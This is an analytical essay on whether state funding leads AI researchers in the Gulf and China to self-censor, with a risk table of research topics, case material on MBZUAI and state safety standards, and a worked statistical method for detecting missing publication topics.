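No one seems to have published such a survey, or any other direct study of self-censorship among AI researchers at state-funded labs. The closest measurement comes from the United States, where the administration began checking federally funded research for unwelcome words in early 2025. *Science under Threat?* (2026) found that economists at universities more dependent on federal money then used the flagged words less when they wrote about gender, race and the environment, even in papers that acknowledged no federal funding. Part of the decline came from papers whose main question was about one of these subjects, so some economists may have dropped topics as well as words.

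The funder of an AI lab in the Gulf has much more power over the lab's staff, but most AI researchers work on subjects further from politics than race or gender. It is hard to say which difference matters more, so the grades below are inferences from what each kind of research involves, not measurements of what researchers avoid.

### The embarrassment test and the permission test

Two tests help sort AI safety questions by risk of self-censorship. The embarrassment test is whether a plausible result could embarrass the funding state or one of its firms. The permission test is whether the work needs data or approval that the state controls.

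Whether a study embarrasses a state depends more on its result than its subject. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier research on internet censorship in China, which found that censors mainly target criticism of the state and content that could lead to collective action. A negative tone was the best predictor of censorship, and positive discussions of sensitive subjects could stay online. Police in the Gulf would probably also welcome a paper showing that their face-recognition cameras were accurate. But a postdoc who wants to study those cameras can't know in advance whether she will find that they are.

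Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the cameras misidentify migrants more often than citizens, and a 10% chance that publishing such a result would bring a penalty. Her overall risk of a penalty is then 5%, well above the 2% at which she gave up a project in the earlier model. If she studied how a small language model does arithmetic, the chance of an embarrassing result might be 1%, and her overall risk would be 0.1%. Researchers in a whole branch of AI can therefore feel free even in a country that heavily punishes embarrassing findings.

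She could also start the camera study and publish only if the cameras turned out to be accurate. This would protect her, but readers would see only the favourable evaluations.

Studies that need permission carry a different risk, because an official who learns of the topic can refuse. Researchers elsewhere may also be unable to do this work, for example when the police hold the only records. The world loses little when a lab in Abu Dhabi avoids a study that needs only public data, because someone in Toronto can do it.

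In the table below, a question is low risk if no plausible result would embarrass the state, medium if a result could show a fault in a state firm's product or business, and high if a result could show wrongdoing by the state itself. The risk goes up one grade if the research needs the state's data or permission. The grades apply to researchers who live in the host state and have no secure job elsewhere.

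| Research question | Worst plausible result | State data or permission? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A model works differently from how people thought | No, if the model is public | Low |
| Adversarial robustness | A common type of model is easy to fool | No, if the model is public | Low |
| Safety testing of a state-backed language model | The national model gives dangerous answers | Only for unreleased models and internal records | Medium; high with internal records |
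| Political censorship in such a model | The model hides facts to protect the government | No | High |
| Facial recognition and predictive policing in the host state | Police systems wrongly single out one group | Yes | Very high |
| Spyware | The state hacked its critics' phones | Usually no | High |
| Chip export controls | A state firm broke American rules | Yes, for purchase and usage records | High |
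| AI used to concentrate political power | The rulers are using AI to escape any check on them | No | High if the paper names the host state, otherwise low |

### Reasons for the grades

Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its answers internally. It requires computers and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which many developers publish. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to fool it. The risk grade for either topic would rise if a researcher chose a politically sensitive target. Finding the part of a state-backed model that makes it refuse questions about the ruling family is a study of censorship, and attacking the cameras that the local police use could also break hacking laws.

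A bad safety result for a state-backed language model would mostly be a commercial embarrassment, but the commercial stakes are growing. In October 2026 the chief executive of G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, said the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). A country that hopes to sell AI abroad has more to lose from a published fault, but it also has more reason to want honest testing, because customers would eventually find the fault themselves. A medium risk rating therefore seems about right.

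Political censorship is riskier to study. *R1dacted* (2025) examines what the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 refuses to discuss. The researchers took sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, wrote ten questions about each person on their list, and searched for more in two public collections of Twitter and Reddit posts, with about 85 million posts in each. They then discarded any question that a screening model flagged as harmful, so that the remaining refusals were more likely to be political. A researcher in Shenzhen could download much of the same material, but she would have far more to lose by publishing her findings.

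Facial recognition and predictive policing (software that forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it) are the only subjects in the table with the highest grade. Dubai's police launched a camera network called Oyoon in 2018. According to the digital rights group SMEX, it reached its target of 300,000 cameras by 2023 and uses facial recognition, licence-plate reading and behaviour analysis. Outsiders can test similar software on public photographs. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites an MIT study, *Gender Shades*, which found that error rates were highest for darker-skinned women. The 2026 paper also cites high rates of false matches in live use in Britain. Researchers would need police records to calculate the equivalent rate for Dubai.

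Investigators usually find spyware by examining a victim's phone, so the state can't stop them by withholding records. SMEX reports that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have used Pegasus, phone-hacking software made by the Israeli firm NSO Group, against journalists and activists. One repeated target was Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights defender whom the UAE later imprisoned. A researcher living in Abu Dhabi would have to meet people like him to do this work, and could become a target herself.

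American export controls restrict who may buy the most advanced AI chips. A study might check whether Chinese users get access to chips in the Gulf that American companies are not allowed to sell to China. If it found that they did, this would mainly embarrass the firm that owned the chips, but the Gulf country where the chips are located could also lose its supply.

How risky it is to write about AI and political power depends mostly on wording. Without using data or accusing anyone, a researcher can write a general paper about how a ruler could use AI to replace disloyal soldiers and officials. If she adds the UAE as an example, she is writing about its president, and insulting him is a serious crime. She can lower the risk from high to low by deleting one paragraph, which makes this subject easy to self-censor while writing.

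### MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, is the main case here because the state founded it by decree in 2019, pays for it and has officials on its board. Its president, Eric Xing, acknowledged "full sponsorship from the UAE government" in MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024). Students receive full scholarships and professors do not have to seek research grants, according to Digital Watch's *UAE university bets on AI to secure global talent*. Professors therefore don't have to choose topics that attract grants, as academics elsewhere often do, but they have only one source of money. Digital Watch adds that analysts think the university may need permanent endowments to outlast changes in the government's priorities.

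*Silicon Oasis*, an article published in the newsletter ChinaTalk under the pseudonym Masa Rick, lists nine trustees of MBZUAI, four of whom hold government posts. The chair, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, runs the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, heads an authority that advises the UAE's president, and is a director of G42. The other trustees include G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and Jassem Al Zaabi, who is on the board of the agency that buys equipment for the armed forces and the Abu Dhabi police. If the postdoc worked at MBZUAI and found that police cameras were faulty, she might be criticising a purchase that one of her university's trustees had overseen.

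In 2024 Xing wrote that most board members came from leading American and British institutions. At most four of the nine members on Masa Rick's list do, but the board changed between the two accounts. Trustees are unlikely to read individual papers, so they matter more for what a cautious researcher or manager would assume about them.

The university has close links with G42 beyond the board. Al Khatib's *Beyond Techwashing* describes the company as an arm of the state, chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, and says it was criticised for its ties to ToTok, a messaging app that the UAE allegedly used for spying. MBZUAI and G42 build language models together. In November 2026, The National's *MBZUAI trains Emirati engineers to use AI in satellite technology* reported that staff of Space42, a satellite company, and Adnoc, the national oil company, were among the first students on the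 university's applied AI programme. About 80% of graduates stay in the UAE, many of them to work for Adnoc, a G42 subsidiary or a state research institute. A student who publishes something damaging about G42 could harm her relationship with a company that works with her supervisor and is her own most likely employer.

MBZUAI researchers have nevertheless tested a state-backed model and published its failures. In *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*, Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024) put 5,799 questions to five language models, including Jais, an Arabic and English model that G42 unveiled in 2023. They tested Jais through its public web service, with the safety filters that ordinary users would meet. Another model, GPT-4o, judged 17.7% of Jais's answers to be harmful on questions about general risks, such as crime, misinformation and private data.

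This is good evidence that researchers at the university can report faults in a national product. But it isn't a severe test of their freedom, because Jais came second to GPT-4o among the five models. The researchers could publish its faults and still report that it was safer than the models from Meta and Alibaba.

The dataset also includes 384 questions about human rights and freedom of expression. The paper's printed examples include whether Egypt's government makes opponents disappear, whether Algeria's intelligence service tortures detainees, and whether Oman restricts the press. None of the printed examples is about the UAE. The full set may contain some, and because it is public, anyone who reads Arabic could check.

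None of the outside reports on MBZUAI discussed here cites a paper from the university that criticises surveillance by the Emirati state. This is only weak evidence that no such paper exists, because the reports were not written to find one and nobody seems to have searched the university's whole output.

### Xing's claim of autonomy

Xing wrote in the 2024 interview that MBZUAI has operated with "full autonomy and freedom to conduct cutting-edge research" since he became its president. He was answering a question about Chinese interests, and added that he had not engaged with the Chinese government or its state enterprises on university policy, partnerships or sponsorship. The interviewer, who worked for the university, didn't ask whether a professor could criticise the UAE.

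Xing's critics didn't ask that either. *MBZUAI Partners With US Tech, Collaborates With PLA Scientists* (Yu, 2024), an article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, traced joint papers with Chinese military universities on subjects such as network security and computer vision. Yu worried that American chips at MBZUAI might help China's army. Exovera's *MBZUAI University Ties to China and Russia* (2025) raised a similar concern about staff with links to Russian defence-related firms. In a letter to the foundation about an earlier article, Xing complained of "guilt-by-association" and said that the university followed American export rules and that its work was open source.

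The two sides are arguing about whether technology leaks out of MBZUAI. Xing could be right about China, or Yu could be right, and we still wouldn't know whether researchers avoid questions about Abu Dhabi's police. Open publication doesn't tell us either, because it makes public only the research that someone chose to do. Masa Rick does raise academic freedom, advising applicants who value it to look at what has happened at New York University's Abu Dhabi campus. That is a reasonable warning about the country but not evidence about MBZUAI.

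### How a funder can change what "safety" means

A state can also influence safety research through its definition of a safe model. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued requirements for companies offering generative AI. The requirements name more than 30 safety risks. The *Translation Snapshot* from Georgetown University's CSET notes that some of these are widely recognised abroad, including algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information. Others concern what a chatbot may say about China's political system and history. The requirements informed a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. A draft companion standard on training data lists content that violates "socialist core values" as the first risk and discrimination as the second.

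The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as CSET explains in a translator's note, so officials could use it to cover political content without changing its meaning. Still, an engineer who follows the standard will treat a frank answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and bomb-making instructions as the same general kind of fault.

Huawei and Zhejiang University developed a model called DeepSeek-R1-Safe. Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring* reports Huawei's claim that the model was "nearly 100 percent successful" at defending against a group of harms that included toxic speech, incitement to crime and politically sensitive content. The rate fell to 40% when testers disguised their requests, for example as role play. Huawei also reported an overall defence score of 83%, higher than its rivals' scores. A buyer can't tell from the overall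 score alone whether the model is better at refusing to help criminals or at refusing to discuss the Communist Party.

Researchers outside China can adopt the same definition. Wang, Zhai and colleagues, most of them from MBZUAI and the company LibrAI, aligned the test in *A Chinese Dataset for Evaluating the Safeguards in Large Language Models* (2024) with Chinese rules on AI. Its examples of harmful questions include a request to describe the "Tank Man" photograph, taken in Beijing in June 1989, and its historical context. Only 316 of the 3,042 questions, about 10%, cover politics, history, regions, society and human rights. Yet most of the unsafe answers were to these questions, and the paper found that they determined the final safety ranking of the five models.

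The problem is more explicit in the Arabic test. Ashraf and colleagues scored each answer on controversial topics from both a government's and the opposition's point of view. On human rights, a safe answer by the government's criteria must, among other things, "refute the claims against the government", while the opposition's criteria require it to confirm abuses, with evidence. When asked whether Lebanon's government was ignoring corruption, Jais answered that this was untrue and that the government was taking action. This answer was safe by the government's criteria and unsafe by the opposition's.

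| Model | Harmful answers, general risks | Harmful answers, regional topics (government view) | Harmful answers, regional topics (opposition view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 54.9% | 33.5% |
| Jais | 17.7% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2 | 23.1% | 56.0% | 36.7% |
| AceGPT | 35.3% | 62.7% | 40.0% |
| Llama3 | 32.5% | 77.5% | 53.1% |

Meta's Llama3 did better than AceGPT on general risks but came last overall because of its answers on regional topics. All five models also looked less safe from the government's point of view than from the opposition's. A combined score based on the government's view would show only that Llama3 was the least safe model, not that it did worst on subjects such as politics and religion. Because Ashraf and colleagues published both views, readers can choose between them or reject both.

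A definition of AI safety can also exclude relevant questions. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that technology companies use the term in a way that ignores abuse by governments. Under that definition, a lab could have an excellent safety programme without ever studying how police use AI.

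A researcher may build a safety test to match the official standard without being afraid, because she thinks that standard defines safety in that country. In that case, the standard's influence on her work is agenda-setting. She is self-censoring only if she would rather not count a model's refusals to answer political questions as successes but does so to avoid trouble.

### Saudi Arabia, Qatar and China

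There is much less evidence about AI research at KAUST in Saudi Arabia and at Qatar's computing institutes. MBZUAI, an Emirati university, published a test in which AceGPT, an Arabic model that KAUST researchers helped to build, did poorly. This suggests that a lab may find it easier to criticise a neighbour's products than its own government's conduct. That freedom has limits, since the Gulf states cooperate closely and may share blacklists of researchers.

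The Qatar Foundation owns Hamad Bin Khalifa University, which houses the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Al Khatib lists the university among the partners that helped develop Jais, along with Carnegie Mellon and New York University's Abu Dhabi campus. A Qatari team testing Jais would therefore be testing a model that its own university had worked on. The grades in the table should apply to KAUST and to Qatar with the names of the state and its firms changed, but no study of either place confirms them.

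China has more institutions that work on AI safety, and the state has closer ties to them. In 2025 the state backed a new network called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founding members include Peking University, Tsinghua University, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and several government think tanks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judges that the government supports the network mainly to take part in global discussions of AI, and that the government's immediate priority is economic growth. But Carnegie also calls the network a significant victory for a group of Chinese policy experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks.

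Those warnings still appear in official research. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in a report that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The think tank also tested code-writing AI models and found that most had inadequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Neither finding implies wrongdoing by the state, and the second could help its regulators.

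The police have a more direct role in some of this work. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes a 2025 report by a think tank under China's industry ministry. One of that report's four authors was from the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police. That author may have contributed useful knowledge about fraud or hacking, but a colleague who wanted to add a chapter on errors in police face recognition would have had to propose it to someone whose ministry uses the technology.

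### Papers written with Chinese state labs

Labs that receive state money publish a great deal about surveillance technology. In December 2025 the consultancy Strategy Risks counted about 3,000 papers that two Chinese state-backed labs, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and Zhejiang Lab, had written with overseas researchers since 2020 (Human Rights Foundation, *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs*, 2025). The foreign co-authors came from universities including MIT, Stanford and Oxford, and some papers acknowledged American or British government funding. The joint research covered tracking several people or objects at once, infrared detection, and gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk.

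The labs' connections to the state and the military are the most worrying part. Since 2020, the director of the Shanghai institute has been a senior scientist from the state company that built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab has received at least $1.25 billion from its provincial government and works with six military institutes.

The number of papers is harder to interpret. *AI entanglements*, from the German research institute MERICS, found nearly 37,000 joint European and Chinese papers relevant to AI between 2017 and 2022, so 3,000 is a small part of the exchange. The Strategy Risks study also uses a broad idea of surveillance. One of its examples is medical imaging research with Stanford, included because the techniques "can be extended" to identifying people on a large scale. In a passage that NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With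 Chinese Labs* quotes, Strategy Risks itself attributes the risk to the labs' links to the defence sector, not to the "scientific framing" of the projects.

The risk of self-censorship depends less on the research topic than on whether researchers are building surveillance tools or examining how people use them. If a team improves gait recognition, the state gets a better tool and has no reason to object. A team that investigates whom the police identify by their gait, and how often the police are wrong, could embarrass the state. Both papers might have "gait recognition" in the title. Researchers at a lab that has published fifty papers on tracking crowds may therefore still not be free to criticise surveillance.

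Some research combines building surveillance tools with examining them. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, researchers asked AI models to write facial recognition code and advise on using it for surveillance, to study the risks. A reader has to look at a paper's question and conclusions to classify it.

Strategy Risks also reviewed about 30 major AI ethics centres and found that only two, the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. The Human Rights Foundation's press release says the rest "remained silent". Their silence may be self-censorship to protect their universities' partnerships. But many academic centres never condemn any government, and the 30 apparently include MIT's computer science laboratory, which isn't an ethics centre. It would help to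 know how many of them condemned American abuses in the same years, and whether centres at universities with more Chinese partnerships were quieter.

### Is technical safety work politically harmless?

A lab director in Abu Dhabi could fairly object that most AI safety research is mathematics and engineering, and that governments don't mind what researchers discover about the inside of a neural network. On this view, state money benefits the field because it pays for people and computers without making researchers compete for grants, and the results are often free to use. For example, MBZUAI has released K2 Think, a reasoning model, as open source. Even SMEX, which is highly critical of Gulf governments, thinks models developed in the region could serve Arabic speakers better than American ones do.

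For interpretability and robustness, this is probably right. Both have low risk grades in the table, and a researcher working on them might well get more done in Abu Dhabi than at a poorer university in a democracy. The Chinese reports on loss of control and cyberattacks also show that safety research can address alarming subjects under an authoritarian government, as long as the danger comes from machines or criminals.

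But research that is harmless to the state may still harm the people it governs. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers, who train models to follow chosen values and rules, are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. A method that reliably stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon can also stop it from explaining how an election was rigged. The paper cites reports of governments in China, Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran trying to shape AI models to suit their politics, and notes that companies could misuse the same methods. DeepSeek-R1-Safe is an example of alignment methods being used for censorship.

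Alignment researchers in these countries may not be censoring themselves, but if they are, the most likely place is the part of a paper that discusses how others could misuse its method. An author in London can write that a government might use the method to suppress criticism, while an author in Abu Dhabi or Beijing can refer to "malicious actors" instead, and reviewers are unlikely to complain.

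A purely technical result can also become political if it gets in the way of something the state wants. Suppose the postdoc gives up on police cameras and tests language models instead. A month before G42 launches a new model for sale abroad, she finds that it will help users design a dangerous pathogen, and that fixing it would take half a year. Her finding has nothing to do with human rights or the ruling family, but it could delay a product that matters to the national economy, and G42's chief executive is a trustee of her university. Ashraf and colleagues published their results for Jais more than a year after its release, and the model compared well with most of its rivals. A published result that had delayed a launch would be much better evidence that a lab's technical research was free.

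## Testing a lab's publications for missing topics

Nobody seems to have searched MBZUAI's whole output for papers that criticise Emirati surveillance, but anyone with a publication database could do this for any university. They would also have to search the output of similar labs not funded by authoritarian states, because most AI researchers never write about surveillance. A large gap between the university and the comparison labs would be a reason to look further, though it would not show the cause.

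The example here is an invented state-funded lab that published 400 papers in five years. Four of them examine the harms of surveillance.

### Defining the topic and collecting the papers

The investigator should write down her definition of the topic before reading any of the lab's papers, or she may adjust it to fit what she finds. She might count a paper if its main question is whether a surveillance system harms people or wrongly singles out a group. A paper that is only about making gait recognition more accurate would not count.

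A researcher testing a lab's publications for missing topics should decide in advance what result would prove her wrong. For example, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a study of how 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences treated racial harm, set out three expectations and named a result that would contradict each one.

Testing one or two topics is enough. If a reviewer tests 20 unrelated topics and counts a topic as a gap when the probability of finding so few papers by chance is less than 5%, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one gap at an ordinary lab. Testing 20 labs and reporting only the worst creates the same problem.

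Free databases such as OpenAlex list each author's institution, but they are incomplete. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAlex had no papers from the AI company Anthropic, so they collected those from its website. A lab's website may leave out papers that its managers would rather not advertise, so it is safer to use both a database and the website.

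The investigator also needs a rule for joint papers, since a paper with one author in Abu Dhabi and nine in Toronto is weak evidence about the Abu Dhabi lab. Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit in proportion to its authors, which shrank their sample by about two fifths. A simpler rule is to count only papers whose first or last author works at the lab, because in computer science the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author heads the group.

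She should not rely on the funders that a paper acknowledges. A professor whose university pays for everything may have no grant to acknowledge.

### Choosing a comparison group

For a branch campus, several universities in democracies would usually be a better comparison than the home campus, which may have a law school and a sociology department that the branch lacks. Their AI departments should be similar in size to the branch's and publish at the same conferences in the same years.

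Those universities have funders too, and that funding can be hard to see. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked the CVs of academics who edited social media papers in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. Public records showed only 14% of the years in which technology companies had funded these editors. If hidden company money also discourages work on surveillance, the comparison group will have too few papers on it, and the state-funded lab will look better than it should.

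In the example, the comparison group published 2,000 papers, and 60 of them, or 3%, examine surveillance harms.

### Coding the papers without seeing the affiliation

Coding means deciding which papers fit the definition. Before the coder starts, someone else should remove the authors' names, affiliations and acknowledgements and shuffle the lab's papers together with the others. The coder will still be able to guess where a paper about cameras in Dubai came from, but won't be able to for most papers.

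Two coders should work separately, and the investigator should then check how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading for a rare topic, because two coders who each marked 3% of papers at random would agree on 94% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Silva and Oduro used language models as coders, and two models agreed 85% of the time both on whether safety or ethics was a main concern of a paper and on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people. Kappa was 0.70 for the second question but only 0.46 for the first, where most papers got the same answer.

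Even a model that wrongly flags only 1% of irrelevant papers would add about four false hits to the lab's four real ones, so a person should read every flagged paper. Silva and Oduro used DeepSeek models, which would be a risky choice for papers about Chinese policing, given what an earlier DeepSeek model refuses to discuss.

Their models processed only titles and abstracts, which is reasonable for 69,290 papers, but a test for self-censorship that did the same could mistake a disguised topic for a missing one. If the postdoc from the earlier sections called her camera study "robustness of biometric systems", only a coder who read the full text would identify its topic.

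### Comparing the shares

At the comparison group's rate of 3%, a lab with 400 papers should have about 12 on surveillance harms. This lab has 4. If every paper independently had a 3% chance of being on the topic, the probability of 4 or fewer would be about 0.7%, which can be calculated with the spreadsheet formula BINOM.DIST(4, 400, 0.03, TRUE).

The real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The comparison group's rate is estimated from 60 papers out of 2,000, so the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as 2.3%, which would make the probability about 4%. One team may also write four papers on the same project, and this clustering makes unusually low counts more common than the formula implies.

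The bigger problem is that the lab may work in different fields from the comparison group. The investigator can adjust for this by calculating the group's rate in each field and applying it to the lab's papers in that field.

| Field | Comparison papers | Share on surveillance harms | Lab's papers | Expected at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and society | 400 | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Computer vision | 800 | 2% | 140 | 2.8 |
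| Language models and machine learning | 800 | 0.5% | 240 | 1.2 |
| Total | 2,000 | 3% | 400 | 6 |

The expected share falls to 1.5%, or 6 papers. A lab would have 4 or fewer by chance about 28% of the time, so a count of 4 would be unremarkable. Only a count of 0 or 1 would fall below the 5% threshold.

Adjusting for field can also hide part of what the investigator is looking for. This lab has only 20 papers on AI and society, perhaps because the state never paid for posts in that field. The investigator should publish both the unadjusted comparison, which measures how much the lab neglects the topic, and the adjusted one, which measures whether its researchers write about it less than people in the same fields elsewhere. The lab's mix of fields accounts for six of the eight papers that seemed to be missing, and chance could easily account for the other two.

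### Small labs and rare topics

Even if a lab published on surveillance harms at the full 3% rate, it would have no papers on the topic among 60 about 16% of the time. Finding none at a small lab is therefore very weak evidence of self-censorship. The rarer the topic, the more papers a lab needs before a count of zero would happen by chance less than 5% of the time.

| Expected share | Papers needed |
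|---|---|
| 3% | 99 |
| 1.5% | 199 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.04% | About 7,700 |

The last row is the realistic one for a narrow definition. Silva and Oduro found only 27 papers, or 0.04%, whose main topic was surveillance and policing. Their count excludes journal papers and papers they classed under other headings, such as fairness, so a broader count would find more. But at the rate they found, a lab with 400 papers would have none 86% of the time. Some topics are rarer still. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), a review of research on nine types of AI system, found two publications on social scoring, one German and one American. With only two publications, nobody could conclude anything from the absence of Chinese ones.

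A normal number of papers on a sensitive topic doesn't prove that a lab is free of self-censorship. If state funding cut the share of surveillance papers among a lab's 400 publications from 3% to 1.5%, the test would detect the drop only about six times in ten.

An investigator studying small labs can pool their papers. Five labs with 60 papers each should have about nine surveillance papers between them at the 3% rate, so finding none would be striking. The result would apply to the group, not to any one lab. If she can't pool labs, she would do better to interview the researchers than to count their papers.

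### How many AI safety papers there are

Testing for AI safety research as a whole would give her far more papers to count. Silva and Oduro found that safety research rose from 0.5% of papers at the ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4%, or 1,282 papers, in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used keywords instead and found 641 papers on security and safety in 2025 at six of those conferences. The counts differ partly because they cover different conferences and partly because they define safety differently, so the lab's share from one can't be fairly compared with the comparison group's share from the other.

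Stanford HAI also counts papers by country on "responsible AI", a broader category that includes fairness, privacy and transparency. China had 812 in 2025, the United States 394, Singapore 112 and the United Kingdom 103. No Gulf state was in the top ten, so none had more than 29. In 2024 the United States led with 788 to China's 322. Stanford HAI considers the reversal consistent with China's lead in AI publishing generally. But the American count halved while the total grew by 19%, so a change in how the index assigned papers to countries could partly explain the drop.

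A more recent count covers only China and only the most advanced AI systems. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the organisation Concordia AI counted 57 safety papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has older figures, based on a very broad definition of AI safety research. It counted 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author and 6,772 with a Chinese one. Carnegie Mellon had the most of any institution (646), followed by Tsinghua (588) and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494). ETO's earlier *Still a drop in the bucket* put the world total for 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, or 2% of all AI research. It attributed 30% of those articles to the United States, compared with 21% in the later figures. The two periods share five years,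 so ETO probably revised its data or method, and investigators should save a copy of whatever they download.

A lab could publish as much safety research as its comparison group without addressing the politically risky questions, because interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) made up 72% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro found. So Tsinghua's high rank doesn't show that its researchers can study the Chinese police.

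### Other explanations for a gap

If a hypothetical lab had published no surveillance papers, even though six would be expected from its mix of fields, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but self-censorship would be only one of several others.

The lab may have hired people who build vision systems and have never studied those systems' effects. The investigator can check this by looking at what they published before joining the lab. The funder may have paid for other subjects, which would be agenda-setting, and its calls for proposals and job advertisements should show this. Or the police may have refused to share their records. Even then, the lab's researchers could have studied surveillance with public data or in another country, so the investigator should check whether they did.

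A lab's researchers may also avoid a topic because they have other interests. An engineer on a three-year contract might care more about robots than about policing in a country she plans to leave. A control topic, such as harm from faulty medical AI, can help distinguish lack of interest from self-censorship. If the lab has few papers on that topic as well, its researchers probably neglect social harms in general. If it has plenty, the lack of papers on surveillance looks more suspicious.

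These explanations can overlap with self-censorship. A researcher may have been too nervous to make a request to the police, and a lab may have no one who studies surveillance because such people were afraid to apply. Funding may also contribute to a sincere lack of interest in a topic. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that conflicts of interest often influence people without their noticing, and that people find reasons for their choices afterwards.

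### What studies of company funding have found

Technology companies fund a great deal of AI research but can't imprison or deport anyone. Studies of their influence therefore give some idea of how far research topics can vary with funding when researchers have much less to fear. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compared the companies' role in AI ethics with the tobacco industry's role in health research.

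Bak-Coleman and colleagues conducted the closest parallel to the publication test, a study of 295 papers about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the papers disclosed a link. The researchers sorted the papers into five topics and compared the share with company ties in each. Ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and sparse in work on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. In the other three topics, including mental health, ties were about as common as expected.

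This pattern would suit companies that prefer research on their users' behaviour to research on their products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether company ties had changed what researchers studied or whether companies had chosen researchers whose interests already suited them. Ten per cent of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support, so the companies were selective about whom they worked with.

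Strauss and colleagues compared five AI companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched for subjects they considered high-risk once a system is in use. Papers on these subjects made up 4% of the companies' total and 6% of the universities', a fairly small difference. The counts for individual subjects vary more. The last column below applies the universities' rate to the companies' 1,527 papers, after the adjustment for joint authorship.

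| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Expected from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive design | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |

Companies published twice as much as expected about their models' false statements, which is evidence that they did not simply avoid embarrassing subjects. They had a commercial reason to study these errors, because a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell. The shortage of medical papers may have nothing to do with avoidance, since several of the universities have medical schools. Avoidance seems most plausible for misinformation, but these results come from keyword searches with no adjustment for field.

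How a study defines a tie to a company also changes its results. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences and counted only funding that the papers acknowledged. By that measure, companies funded 11% of papers in 2020 and 9% in 2022. An earlier study that it summarises counted any financial tie between an author and a big technology company, and found such ties in 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in top journals.

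Studies of the wider field disagree about whether company involvement limits research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites work showing that AI research, especially when companies take part, increasingly concentrates on a small number of tasks and methods. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) cites a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that academics with industry funding published more and could take up more novel questions. A rich state could have both effects if it gave researchers the computers for ambitious work while steering them away from a few subjects.

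### Designs that can separate the explanations

Comparing the same researchers' publications before and after they join a lab largely rules out hiring as an explanation for missing topics. This is practical on a large scale. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) traced the careers of 60,701 AI researchers and found that about 8% had moved from universities to companies. An investigator could trace moves to state-funded labs the same way.

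A researcher testing for self-censorship would also need to follow people who changed jobs, because a new job may change anyone's topics. Suppose surveillance papers fell from 3% to 1% of the output of people who joined state-funded labs, and from 3% to 2.5% for those who joined similar labs in democracies. Moving alone would account for half a percentage point of the drop, leaving 1.5 points unexplained. The funder's priorities or a lack of data could still be responsible. To test for these, she could look only at cheap studies of public data, which need neither a large grant nor police records. If those disappeared too, fear or a change of interests would be more likely. Some people may have moved because they wanted to change subject, so she should check whether their surveillance work was already declining before they left.

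Comparing preprints with published versions can reveal self-censorship during revision. Many AI researchers post a preprint, an early public draft, months before a journal or conference publishes the paper, and preprint servers usually keep every version. The investigator would look for a deleted country name or table, or a vaguer description of who was harmed. Reviewers and page limits also lead to cuts, so she would need to count the same kinds of changes in papers from the comparison group. This method misses authors who censored themselves before posting a preprint.

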